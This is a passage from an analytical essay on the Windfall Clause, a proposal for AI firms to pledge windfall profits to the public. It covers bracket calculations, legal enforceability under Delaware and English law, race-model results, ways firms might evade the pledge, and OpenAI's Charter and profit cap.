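The other case is in dollars. Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when by one forecast GWP will be $268 trillion in 2010 prices. The brackets then begin at $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and the firm owes:

- nothing on its first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion

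The total is $488.12 billion, again about a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity, so the lowest rate requires only ordinary generosity. The 20% rate is close to the American federal corporate tax rate of 21% and is in effect a second tax. They find it hard to imagine any firm reaching the 50% rate, because even with a profit margin of 20%, its revenue would have to equal half of GWP.

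Each rate is marginal, so it applies only to the profit within its bracket. The rate jumps from 1% to 20% when profit passes 1% of GWP, but the total owed rises gradually, because a firm that earns one more dollar at that point owes only 20 cents more.

A cruder rule could charge 20% of *all* profit once a firm crossed the line. In an economy the size of today's, a firm just below the line would earn about $1.18 trillion and owe about $11 billion. If it earned slightly more, it would suddenly owe $237 billion, and it would need a profit of about $1.47 trillion before it was as well off as before. Until then it would have good reason to hide profits or waste money. With marginal rates, the share of profit that a firm gives away rises gradually:

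| Profit as a share of GWP | Owed as a share of GWP | Owed as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.809% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18% |
| 20% | 6.809% | 34% |

Payments of $488 billion a year would exceed what all Americans gave to charity in 2018, and they could transform global health. But if ten billion people shared the money equally, each would get about $49, far less than the $40,000 basic income that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn considered. The payments couldn't replace the wages of most of the world's workers, so if AI did cause mass unemployment, governments would still have to tax the gains.

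O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and don't offer the clause as a substitute for taxes. They tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace a signatory's duties under the clause, so the firm wouldn't pay twice. An independent body could decide whether a particular tax was good enough.

### What companies would owe in 2026

According to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, GWP was $118.35 trillion in 2025. On that figure, a signatory would start to owe money at a profit of $118.35 billion and reach the 20% rate at $1.18 trillion.

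The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) reported a pre-tax profit of $141.45 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026, about 0.12% of GWP. If it had signed, it would have owed

1% × ($141.45 billion − $118.35 billion) ≈ $231 million

or 0.16% of its profit, about half of what Gilead gave away in 2015.

The amount owed would now be growing fast. In the following six months, NVIDIA made another $141.41 billion before tax. Its operating income, which excludes gains on investments, was $77.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If the last quarter of its financial year only matches that, its operating income for the year will be about $272 billion. If GWP also grows by 6%, as it did in 2025, NVIDIA would owe roughly $1.5 billion. To reach the 20% rate, it would still have to earn about four times as much as in the October quarter, and sustain that for a year.

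When O'Keefe and colleagues made the same comparison with figures for 2018, they found only one company with profits above 0.1% of GWP: Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which made $111 billion. Apple came second with about $60 billion. These appear to be profits after tax, although the clause would count profit before tax. NVIDIA exceeded the threshold on either measure, since its profit after tax was $120 billion.

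NVIDIA may not be the only company above the threshold now. Aramco was above it in 2018, and the largest technology platforms, such as Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft, also earn profits on this scale. These are all established businesses in chips, oil, devices, advertising or software, though some also develop AI. NVIDIA publishes AI models of its own, but about 90% of its revenue in the year to January came from selling chips and networking equipment to data centres. If only specialised AI developers had signed the clause, it would have collected nothing from NVIDIA, one of the biggest winners of the AI boom so far.

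Under a profit-based clause, a developer that ran at a loss would owe nothing, however large its revenue. A developer that spent everything it earned on getting ahead could become extremely powerful and still owe nothing until it cut its spending or its revenue outgrew its costs.

A company can even report a loss because it has become more valuable. Some companies borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the right to exchange the loan, and the company may have to record the increase as a charge against its profit.

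The founders and early investors of an AI company can become very rich from shares in a business that has never had a profitable year. The clause would also treat the company and its corporate investors unevenly. If a young AI company rises in value, a corporate investor that owns part of it may have to count the gain as profit, while the AI company itself counts nothing. About $23.7 billion of NVIDIA's pre-tax profit in the six months to July, for example, came from gains on shares in other companies.

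### Tying the promise to company value

O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that profit might be the wrong measure and described several alternatives. They thought a function based on market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, was especially promising. Managers can lower reported profit by spending more, but they can't push down the share price without angering shareholders. But under such a function, a company could owe a large sum in a year when it had no profit to pay it from.

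A firm could pay in shares instead of cash. Suppose it has 100 million shares and promises to issue 25 million new ones to the distributor if the firm's value passes a certain level. The distributor then owns 25 of 125 million shares and receives 20% of all later dividends. An investor who used to own 10% of the company now owns 8%. The firm hands over no cash, and the recipients benefit from its growth even while it reinvests all its profits. The firm could arrange this by giving the distributor bonds that turn into shares only if the firm earns a windfall.

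These shares would carry no votes, because handing over control of a company raises further legal problems. The recipients would therefore have no say in how the firm used its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly avoid the question of who should control advanced AI, and treat profit-sharing as a useful place to start.

An earlier proposal, the Sovereign Automation Fund, would also share control. A public fund would buy shares in AI companies straight away and give everyone in the world votes that they couldn't sell. But buying meaningful stakes would be extremely expensive, and directors can use a "poison pill" defence to stop an outsider from acquiring even 10 to 15% of a company. Alphabet's corporate structure rules out such a purchase altogether. The clause is cheaper and easier to accept because firms give up nothing at first, but this also means the public gets less.

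Another variant limits how much each investor can make. When O'Keefe and colleagues were writing, OpenAI had such a structure, and its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. A cap directly limits the fortunes of a few lucky shareholders. Once they reach it, they are still owners but have nothing more to gain from the company.

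The function could also depend on a firm's prospects when it signs. The same promise costs five times as much in expectation to a firm with a 5% chance of a windfall as to one with a 1% chance, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that firms more likely to earn a windfall might promise less. This would make it easier for leading companies to sign, but it would also reduce payments from the firms most likely to owe them.

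### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues give four criteria for a good distributor. It should be effective, doing as much good as possible with each dollar or, on a narrower view, repairing the harm AI has done. It should be accountable, so that its managers can't divert the money to themselves or their friends. Rules could require two people to approve every transaction or reward whistleblowers. It should be legitimate to the people it serves, who might elect some of its managers or have a right to challenge them in court. And it should have the support of the firms, which might want public credit or some influence over the spending.

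These aims conflict once somebody has to divide the money. If about 195 countries shared the $488 billion equally, each would get $2.5 billion, which is about $250,000 per person in Tuvalu, with its roughly 10,000 people, and less than $2 per person in India. Dividing the money equally among people avoids this, but then the rich get the same $49 as everyone else. Spending it where it does the most good would send most of it to the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that projects in every country could receive a set amount, perhaps in proportion to population.

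Their appendix sketches three possible distributors:

| Fund | Who decides | What the money does | What the firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Experts from several countries | Pays for the projects that do most for human welfare per dollar | Publicity from successful projects |
| Windfall Trust | Trustees acting for every living person, or every adult, equally | Makes payments to everyone and invests for future beneficiaries | Goodwill, and perhaps a buyout |
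| AI for Good Fund | A board of governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives | Pays teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals | A role in the work, and a demonstration that AI is useful |

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund prioritizes effectiveness. To prevent corruption, several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. Normally only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The fund's charter could therefore give an outside party the right to inspect the fund's work and sue it. Even so, a small group of unelected experts would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on behalf of people who had never heard of them.

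The Windfall Trust has a stronger claim to legitimacy, because everyone would be an equal beneficiary and could hold the trustees to their legal duties. Having several trusts in different countries could allow payments to continue if one government seized the money in its territory. Equal cash payments are probably less effective, though. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that treating children for worms and preventing malaria did more good per dollar than giving out cash.

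The trust also appeals to firms because it could use its money to buy the winning company or some of its assets, which would return part of the donation to the shareholders. A buyout would also give the world's population ownership of the technology, which the clause alone does not do.

The AI for Good Fund would divide its work among teams for fields such as health, the environment and infrastructure. A board would create, merge and close the teams as needs changed. A firm might pay part of what it owed by giving these teams access to its AI, but only if a team asked for it. Somebody would then have to price that access. If the firm were close to a monopoly, there would be no market price to go by, and it could meet much of its obligation with a service that cost very little to provide.

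### Whether company law allows the promise

Directors have to act in the best interests of their company, which could prevent them from promising away a large part of its future profits. O'Keefe and colleagues examine this problem mainly under the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated. Delaware allows companies to give to charity. Its courts also follow the business judgment rule, under which they don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake in the outcome.

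A gift must also be reasonable in size. Delaware courts use the federal tax code as a rough guide, which lets companies deduct donations of up to 10% of taxable income. In the only Delaware case to consider the limit, shareholders challenged a company's donation to a museum for its chief executive's art collection. The parties disagreed whether the gift was worth 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court found it reasonable without settling the figure, and the state's Supreme Court agreed. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

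Under the example function, a firm would give away more than 10% of its profit once that profit passed about 1.9% of GWP. A shareholder could call this unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, when a windfall was unlikely and decades away.

"The Windfall Clause" compares the promise to share options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the right to buy shares at six cents each. Investors had valued the company at about $100 million earlier that year. When Zuckerberg used the options in 2012 and 2013, they were worth more than $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a small start-up, but nobody in 2005 could know how much the options would be worth.

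The comparison is good on timing but weaker on what the company gets in return. Options give an executive a direct reason to make the company more valuable. The benefits to a company that signed the clause would be harder to measure: public goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps a lower risk of hostile regulation. Courts have accepted goodwill as a reason for corporate gifts, so these benefits are probably enough to justify signing while the expected cost is low. As a firm's prospects improve, the expected cost rises and the legal case gets weaker, which is another reason to sign early.

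The promise would probably bind a firm that later changed its mind. American courts generally enforce pledges to charity even if the donor gets nothing back. California and New York also require somebody to have acted on the pledge, but setting up an organisation to distribute the money should meet that requirement.

A shareholder would usually have three years from signing to challenge the clause. In one Delaware case, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ship-chartering contract from 1986. The court rejected his argument that each payment was a new wrong, because the payments only carried out an existing contract. Under the same rule, a shareholder who first objected when the windfall arrived would be decades too late. O'Keefe and colleagues also think a court would be reluctant to block the payments at that stage, because doing so would take away an innocent distributor's contractual rights.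 They admit that judges might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

*The Windfall Clause* covers Chinese law much more briefly and stresses that none of its authors is an expert on it. China's Company Law directs companies to "bear social responsibilities", and its tax rules are slightly more generous to corporate donors than the American ones. This suggests a Chinese company could lawfully sign the clause. But the duty in the Company Law is an aspiration that courts don't enforce, and a distributor would need a court willing to make the company pay.

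## Would firms sign, and would the promise hold?

The Windfall Clause is voluntary, so it achieves little unless the firm that earns a windfall has signed it and then pays. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss many reasons why a firm might not sign or pay, and they admit that some of their replies to these objections are tentative. Later critics have found further problems.

### Why a likely winner would sign

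O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a firm that expects to win has reason to promise its profits away. Customers, employees and governments may think better of the firm as soon as it signs, while any large payment is probably decades away and so costs little today. AI companies also compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom have protested against how their employers use AI. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study that found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

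The firm might also lose the money even if it didn't sign. If it earned a windfall while many people were losing their jobs, governments would come under pressure to tax it heavily or seize its assets. If the clause only replaces such a tax, the firm gets credit for generosity at no extra cost.

That depends on governments accepting the donations in place of tax, and a private contract can't make them. The pseudonymous critic Larks points out in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the clause counts profit before tax, so the tax and the donation could add up to more than the firm earns. In the clause's 50% bracket, for example, a firm facing a 60% profits tax with no deduction for donations would owe $1.10 on each extra dollar of profit. Counting profit after tax would solve this.

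Signing might also look like a boast that the firm expects to dominate the world economy, which could draw hostility from politicians. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that signing should suggest the opposite, because directors have a duty to their shareholders and should be less willing to sign the more likely a windfall becomes. This is a good answer to the worry about boasting, but it makes the original problem worse, because it implies that the firms most likely to earn a windfall are the least likely to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, which is why they wanted firms to sign early.

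### Adding the clause to a race

Firms could have another reason to sign if the clause made the race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In that model, firms trade safety for speed, and "enmity", e, measures how much a firm minds a rival's safe victory.

In the extended model, the winner gives away a share of the prize, τ. Firms also have a "donation enmity", d, which measures how much they dislike where the money goes. If d = 0, a donation is worth as much to them as keeping the money, and if d = 1, it is as bad as a disaster. When the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets

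1 − τd

and each loser gets

(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm can't hold out and benefit from its rivals' promises. It has to compare a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has.

As in the original model, sharing reduces enmity, here to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd), which lets the leader be more careful. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 40%. The formulas give these results for different pledges:

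| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 53% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging about 53%, just enough to make the race completely safe. It gives up part of the prize but is much more likely to survive and keep the rest.

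Bova and colleagues also ask what firms would agree to before they know who is ahead. In their basic case, with two firms, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, so each gets 1 − d for certain. Both should therefore sign if d is below about 0.42, since 1 − d is then more than 0.58.

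Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose. With five firms instead of two, a firm's expected payoff without a clause falls to about 0.33, so a full pledge is worth making if d is below about 0.67. Firms would then sign even if they would rather a rival won and kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes. If enmity is also at its maximum, the limit on d rises to about 0.93.

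Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the clause after learning who was ahead. Unless the leader is already completely safe, it would accept some version of the clause whenever d is no more than 0.5, and sometimes when d is higher.

This conclusion seems too strong. A leader may be willing to accept some clause and still want to escape the one it signed. Suppose both firms in the basic case pledged everything and d is 0.4. The leader can expect 0.6 under the clause. It would do better without the clause whenever its advantage was greater than 0.3, which happens in about 72% of races. A leader that far ahead would have been fairly careful anyway, so its withdrawal would harm safety less than it would harm the people expecting the money.

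The size of the pledge matters too. Under the windfall function O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, a firm earning 2% of GWP gives away about a tenth of its profit. In the table above, a pledge of that size reduces the risk only from 40% to 36%. The model supports a much more demanding clause than the one they presented to firms as inexpensive.

The model also leaves out multiple winners, competing governments and renegotiation by firms, any of which could change the result. Bova and colleagues list these as subjects for later work, along with the brackets of the actual windfall function.

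### Whether investors would go elsewhere

Even a firm that wanted to sign might worry about its investors. If two similar AI companies need money and only one has promised to share its windfall, the other can offer a higher return. Investors could then fund the company that made no promise and help it win.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay in shares instead of cash, and that later investors could buy new shares with a stronger claim to the windfall than the recipients have.

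In an online discussion of the proposal, a former equity analyst objected that paying in shares rather than cash makes almost no difference. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and has 100 million shares, each worth $1,000. If it donates $1 billion in cash, it is worth $99 billion and each share is worth $990. If it instead issues $1 billion of new shares to the distributor, the company is still worth $100 billion, but the original investors own only 99% of it, so their shares are also worth $990 each. The company can also turn one kind of payment into the other by selling shares to raise cash or using cash to buy shares back.

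Giving new investors a stronger claim doesn't help much either, because priority usually matters in bankruptcy, when the company owes nothing under the clause. Investors are worried about losing money when the company does extremely well.

The company could exempt new shares from the clause. That would protect new investors, but it would also let the company avoid its obligation. A start-up could sign while its founders owned all the shares, then spend years issuing exempt shares to raise money and pay staff. If the original shares shrank to 1% of the total, a 50% rate would take only 0.5% of profit. The company could then buy back the remaining original shares and owe nothing.

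A later suggestion was to create the recipients' shares at signing and hold them in trust. The shares would be worth very little at first and pay out only after a great success. Investors would know exactly what they were buying, although the promise would still cost them something.

How much the clause costs a firm's investors depends on why they are investing. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that windfalls are so unlikely that they account for very little of a signatory's present value, so the clause should hardly discourage investment or innovation. This is plausible for an established company with steady profits, but much less so for a start-up whose investors are betting on an enormous success. Suppose a start-up is worth $10 billion only because it has a 1% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion. A clause that takes a tenth of that $1 trillion reduces the company's value today by $1 billion,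 or 10%, and the percentage would be the same if success were less likely.

If all the leading companies signed, investors could not easily turn to a rival that had not. But the first to sign would be at a disadvantage until the others followed.

### Hiding or selling the windfall

A signatory that earned a windfall could save hundreds of billions of dollars a year by getting out of its promise. Moving its profits to a subsidiary probably wouldn't work, because the contract could count the profits of the whole corporate group. Paying everything to shareholders before the distributor asked for its share would probably fail too, because American companies can pay dividends only out of what remains after their debts, and a binding obligation under the clause would be a debt.

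A firm that signed could also sell its AI to a company that hadn't. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this wouldn't benefit the firm's shareholders. In their example, the AI is worth X to the firm, but two thirds of that will go to the distributor, so it is worth only X/3 to shareholders.

Suppose X is $9 trillion. The shareholders can expect $3 trillion if the firm keeps the AI. If an outside buyer offers $6 trillion, the sale price counts as profit, so the distributor takes two thirds of that as well and the shareholders get $2 trillion. They shouldn't accept less than $9 trillion, and at that price the distributor still gets $6 trillion.

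This works only if the clause takes the same proportion of the sale price as it would have taken of the later profits. It also assumes that the firm knows what the AI is worth, sells it for a price that reflects this, and gets no share of what the buyer earns afterwards.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by the law student John Bridge, describes a sale that violates the last two assumptions. Suppose a large shareholder in company A privately believes that one of A's business units will soon earn a windfall. The shareholder pushes A to sell the unit to company B, which hasn't signed the clause. B pays with its own shares, and A passes these on to its shareholders.

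If outsiders value the unit at $60 billion, the sale might leave A's profit far below 0.1% of GWP, and A would owe nothing. When the unit later earns trillions, A's shareholders profit as owners of B, and the distributor gets nothing. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove the unit's true value, bad faith or negligence by A, and bad faith by B. English courts can disregard a sham company that exists only to dodge an obligation, but B could be a real business that paid a fair price on the evidence available.

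Bridge adds that shareholders don't always wait for the highest long-run return. Some might accept a lower price to get their money now, while a government might be patient enough to pay more than X. That wouldn't necessarily hurt the recipients, since they would get their share of the higher price, but the government would control the AI.

### A firm more powerful than the court

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that closing every loophole in advance may be impossible, in a critique that later appeared online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. Leike imagines a firm that makes $11 trillion in a year and would have to give away nearly all of it. The firm could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid paying for just that year. If the people who drafted the clause had spent $10 million, a very generous budget, the firm could outspend them a million to one.

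Leike doubted that any legal system had faced such a mismatch. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners over a leaflet. The campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the campaigners hadn't had a fair trial.

The windfall function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched is less demanding than the clause Leike had in mind. In a world economy the size of 2025's, it would take about $2 trillion from a profit of $11 trillion. The firm could still spend 200,000 times the drafting budget and break even.

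A commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns. After a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars won't help it much. Governments that expected to benefit might also pay for the distributor's lawyers. These are good replies if the dispute is a long trial over a clear promise. They are less reassuring about loopholes, because the firm could use any loophole that the drafters had missed decades earlier.

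A firm could also go outside the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest several safeguards:

- choosing courts with wide reach and reliable enforcement
- giving the distributor part ownership of the firm
- making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees
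- giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court

The first two could be in place long before a dispute. The last two are weaker, because they work only if a firm that is already breaking its promise hands over money or technology to its opponent. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law after transformative AI arrives.

### What an English court could do

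Even honest courts may not have a strong enough remedy. English law is a useful test because companies around the world often choose it for their contracts. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge concludes that signing the clause would probably not breach directors' duties and that company law would prevent a firm from avoiding it by paying dividends early. The main problems are in contract law.

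If a firm breaks a contract, an English court usually awards the other side enough money to put it in the position it would have been in if the firm had kept its promise. But the court ignores possible losses that are only "remote speculation". Suppose a firm sells its most promising AI a year before it would have earned a windfall. The distributor would have to convince a judge that the firm had been about to earn more than 1% of the world's output. The distributor no longer faces this difficulty once the profits are in the firm's accounts, so it is easier for a firm to escape its promise before then.

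The firm may therefore save money by breaking its promise. Suppose it expects to owe $500 billion if it keeps it. If it breaks the contract, there is a 30% chance that a court will make it pay the full amount and a 70% chance that it will pay nothing. The expected cost of breaking the contract is then $150 billion plus legal fees.

A court can sometimes order a firm to carry out its promise instead of paying damages. It won't do this if the promise was purely a gift, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent buyer. Bridge recommends that the distributor give the firm something in return for its promise, and that the firm pay in a special class of shares, because English judges are more willing to order the transfer of something the claimant couldn't buy elsewhere.

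Bridge also considers letting a panel of AI experts decide what the distributor has lost. They might take the prospect of a windfall more seriously than a judge would. But the firm would have to agree to the panel and would want sceptics on it.

O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the duty to perform a contract in good faith would close loopholes the drafters had missed. English judges rarely read such a duty into a contract and have tended to interpret it narrowly even when the contract includes it. Drafters could reduce this problem by explaining the clause's purpose and explicitly banning particular kinds of evasion. Bridge still ended the study less confident in a clause governed by English law, and advised British firms to look for another country's law to govern theirs. Bridge, who was a student, also recommended getting an experienced barrister's opinion.

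### Competition law and publicity

Competition law could cause trouble even for a firm that wants to keep its promise. If several AI companies signed and publicly encouraged others to do the same, the British regulator might treat this as coordination between competitors. It could fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and their agreements would be void. A firm that had just earned a windfall might accept the fine to be free of its promise. Bridge thinks such a ruling is unlikely but advises companies and industry bodies not to publicise the clause.

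Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, are less worried about European Union law. A company can promise money to a charitable trust without agreeing anything with a competitor. The legal risk comes from an "agreement to agree", in which rivals each promise to sign if the others do. A regulator might also object that companies would hold back production to avoid triggering large payments. Hua and Belfield consider this risk low, especially if the rates rise in steps, because the regulator would need solid evidence of the effect. They would still prefer companies to sign independently.

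This creates two problems for the case for signing. First, a company can't earn much goodwill from a promise it keeps quiet about, so Bridge's advice would remove one of the main benefits. Hua and Belfield instead recommend good publicity, so that investors see a triggered clause as a sign of success. Second, the model's safety benefits come from everyone signing together, but the legally safest clause is one that each company signs alone. Bova and colleagues' version takes effect only when every competitor has signed, which is close to the "agreement to agree" that companies are supposed to avoid.

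Regulators could remove much of this uncertainty by telling companies in advance what they would allow. Bridge notes that the British regulator gives free, non-binding opinions on new questions. AI companies seem to want clearer guidance. Lawfare reports that they fear American competition authorities will scrutinize cooperation with rivals, even on safety, and quotes Anthropic asking for clarity.

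### Who controls the money

Even if a firm signs, earns a windfall and pays in full, somebody has to decide where the money goes. Larks thinks that in practice the firm's management would decide, and that the clause would therefore make winning even more attractive.

Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company can do as they like with 10% of the profits. If the company gives away half its profits, the executive's own share falls to 5%, but they may also direct the 50% that goes to charity, some of which would otherwise have gone to pension funds and small investors. They can't spend the charitable money on themselves, but many very rich people want to change the world in some way, and for them a huge charitable fund may be almost as good as personal wealth.

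A rival with different politics would find this alarming. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally, and Larks's argument shows what happens if they don't. Return to the leader with an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, and suppose the company pledges half the prize. The winner chooses the causes and values the donations as much as keeping the money. The loser considers them 80% as bad as a disaster. A safe victory is then worth 1 to the winner and

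0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

to the loser. Enmity has risen from 0.5 to 0.65, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to about 54%.

One reader replied that O'Keefe and colleagues never proposed to let chief executives spend the money. Their sketches give it to a separate distributor, such as a trust. Larks answered that they knew of no firm that had set up a binding trust of this kind, and that management would probably have a lot of influence over any such trust. Board oversight might not help much, since many technology founders have boards full of friends or shares with extra votes.

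Larks proposes naming the recipients before anyone wins, ideally the same ones for every firm. Equal cash payments to everyone in the world would leave the winner with little to decide. The proposal seems right, and it would also make rivals less hostile to the donations. But it conflicts with one of O'Keefe and colleagues' suggestions, to win firms over by giving them some influence over the spending.

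### Sharing income without sharing power

Fixing the recipients in advance would keep the winner from controlling the donations, but the winner would still control the AI. The winner would also keep most of its profits, which it could spend on more computing power, lobbying or buying competitors.

People can't rely on existing competition law to deal with the rest either. American law punishes a monopoly only if the company gained or kept that position by unfair means, so a firm that had simply built much better AI might not have broken the law.

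Recent critics of the AI industry have focused on power. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* treats AI as fundamentally a matter of power concentrating in the largest technology companies. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, argues that a few individuals are also gaining control within these companies, partly because investors and founders have won changes in state corporate law that favour insiders. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* makes the related criticism that both the clause and basic income rely entirely on redistributing wealth after a few companies have captured it.

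The clause is worth having as a way to share income, even if it does nothing about control. But the payments could make control harder to challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues list among the benefits to firms that people who expected to gain from a signatory's success might press their governments not to interfere with it. The prospect of that support would help persuade a company to sign, but the payments would also give millions of people a financial reason to oppose breaking the company up, taxing it more heavily or slowing down its work on AI.

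## What AI developers promised and what became of it

No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI didn't sign one, although it helped fund *The Windfall Clause* and the paper's lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, listed an OpenAI address when it came out in 2020. Developers have made other promises to share the gains from AI. Some were only statements of principle, while others changed how a company was owned. These promises are the best evidence so far of what happens to such a commitment when it becomes expensive to keep.

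### Principles that nobody could enforce

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is a list of 23 principles from that year's conference on beneficial AI. Principle 15 is that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity. Principle 23 is that people should develop superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that are widely shared, and that it should benefit everyone "rather than one state or organization". Except for the quoted phrase, Principle 23 is almost the same as the common good principle Bostrom proposed in 2014.

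The principles have collected 5,720 signatures, and anyone can add their name online. People sign as individuals, so a signature doesn't commit their employer. The principles also don't specify who should share the prosperity, how much of it or through what institution. The head of an AI company could sign and still keep all the money the company made without breaking a contract, and critics could do no more than point to the signature.

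In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". It also said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity.

The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

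In the race model, OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI would be very valuable, because a leader could be more careful if it knew the runner-up would help. But the leader has to believe the promise, and OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI. OpenAI could therefore keep competing for as long as it thought that it was ahead or that its rivals were careless.

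OpenAI gave the Charter some legal force in 2019, when it began to take money from investors. All investors and employees had to sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their own financial stake. The agreements protected OpenAI from its investors if it chose to keep its promise, but gave rivals and others outside the company no way to make it do so.

### How the profit cap worked

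OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, which its nonprofit couldn't easily raise. It therefore created a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors could make a large but limited profit:

1. Investors put in money, and employees received stakes as part of their pay.
2. Each of them agreed in advance to a cap on their total return. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times what they had put in.
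3. They could receive profits until they reached the cap.
4. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

TechCrunch used the example of someone who invested $10 million in the first round. The money would be divided like this:

| Total earned by the stake | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
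| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The cap on returns, at a hundred times the investment, was too high to matter if OpenAI had only ordinary success, so some people doubted that it limited anything. But OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and employees, and nearly all of that value would then go to the nonprofit.

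Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online note that collects the public evidence, reports that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI hadn't acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of ten times the investment would rise to 62 times after ten years. An investment below its cap would never reach it by growing at the same 20% a year.

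The cap and the Windfall Clause have the same purpose but differ in almost every detail:

| | OpenAI's profit cap | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An investor's total return reaches the agreed multiple | The firm's profit in one year passes 0.1% of gross world product, with much higher rates above 1% |
| What it takes | Everything above the cap | 1%, then 20%, then 50% of further profit in the sketched version |
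| Who receives the money | OpenAI's own nonprofit | A separate distributor |
| Who can change it | OpenAI and its investors, with the nonprofit's agreement | The firm and the distributor, by agreement |

The cap was potentially much more generous than the clause. The Information reported in 2024 that, according to documents given to investors, OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive about $100 billion in total. Under the clause, a firm can earn more than that every year and owe nothing.

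The cap was weaker in that the other party to the bargain, OpenAI's nonprofit, was the company's parent, and some of the nonprofit's directors also worked for the company. A separate distributor would have a clear duty to refuse if a firm asked to keep more of its money. OpenAI had rules to limit the conflict of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and only those without stakes could vote on matters such as payouts. But OpenAI also reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes".

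### Why OpenAI removed the cap

OpenAI at first planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. In May 2025, after talks with Jennings and the attorney general of California, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but that it would still remove the cap on investors' returns.

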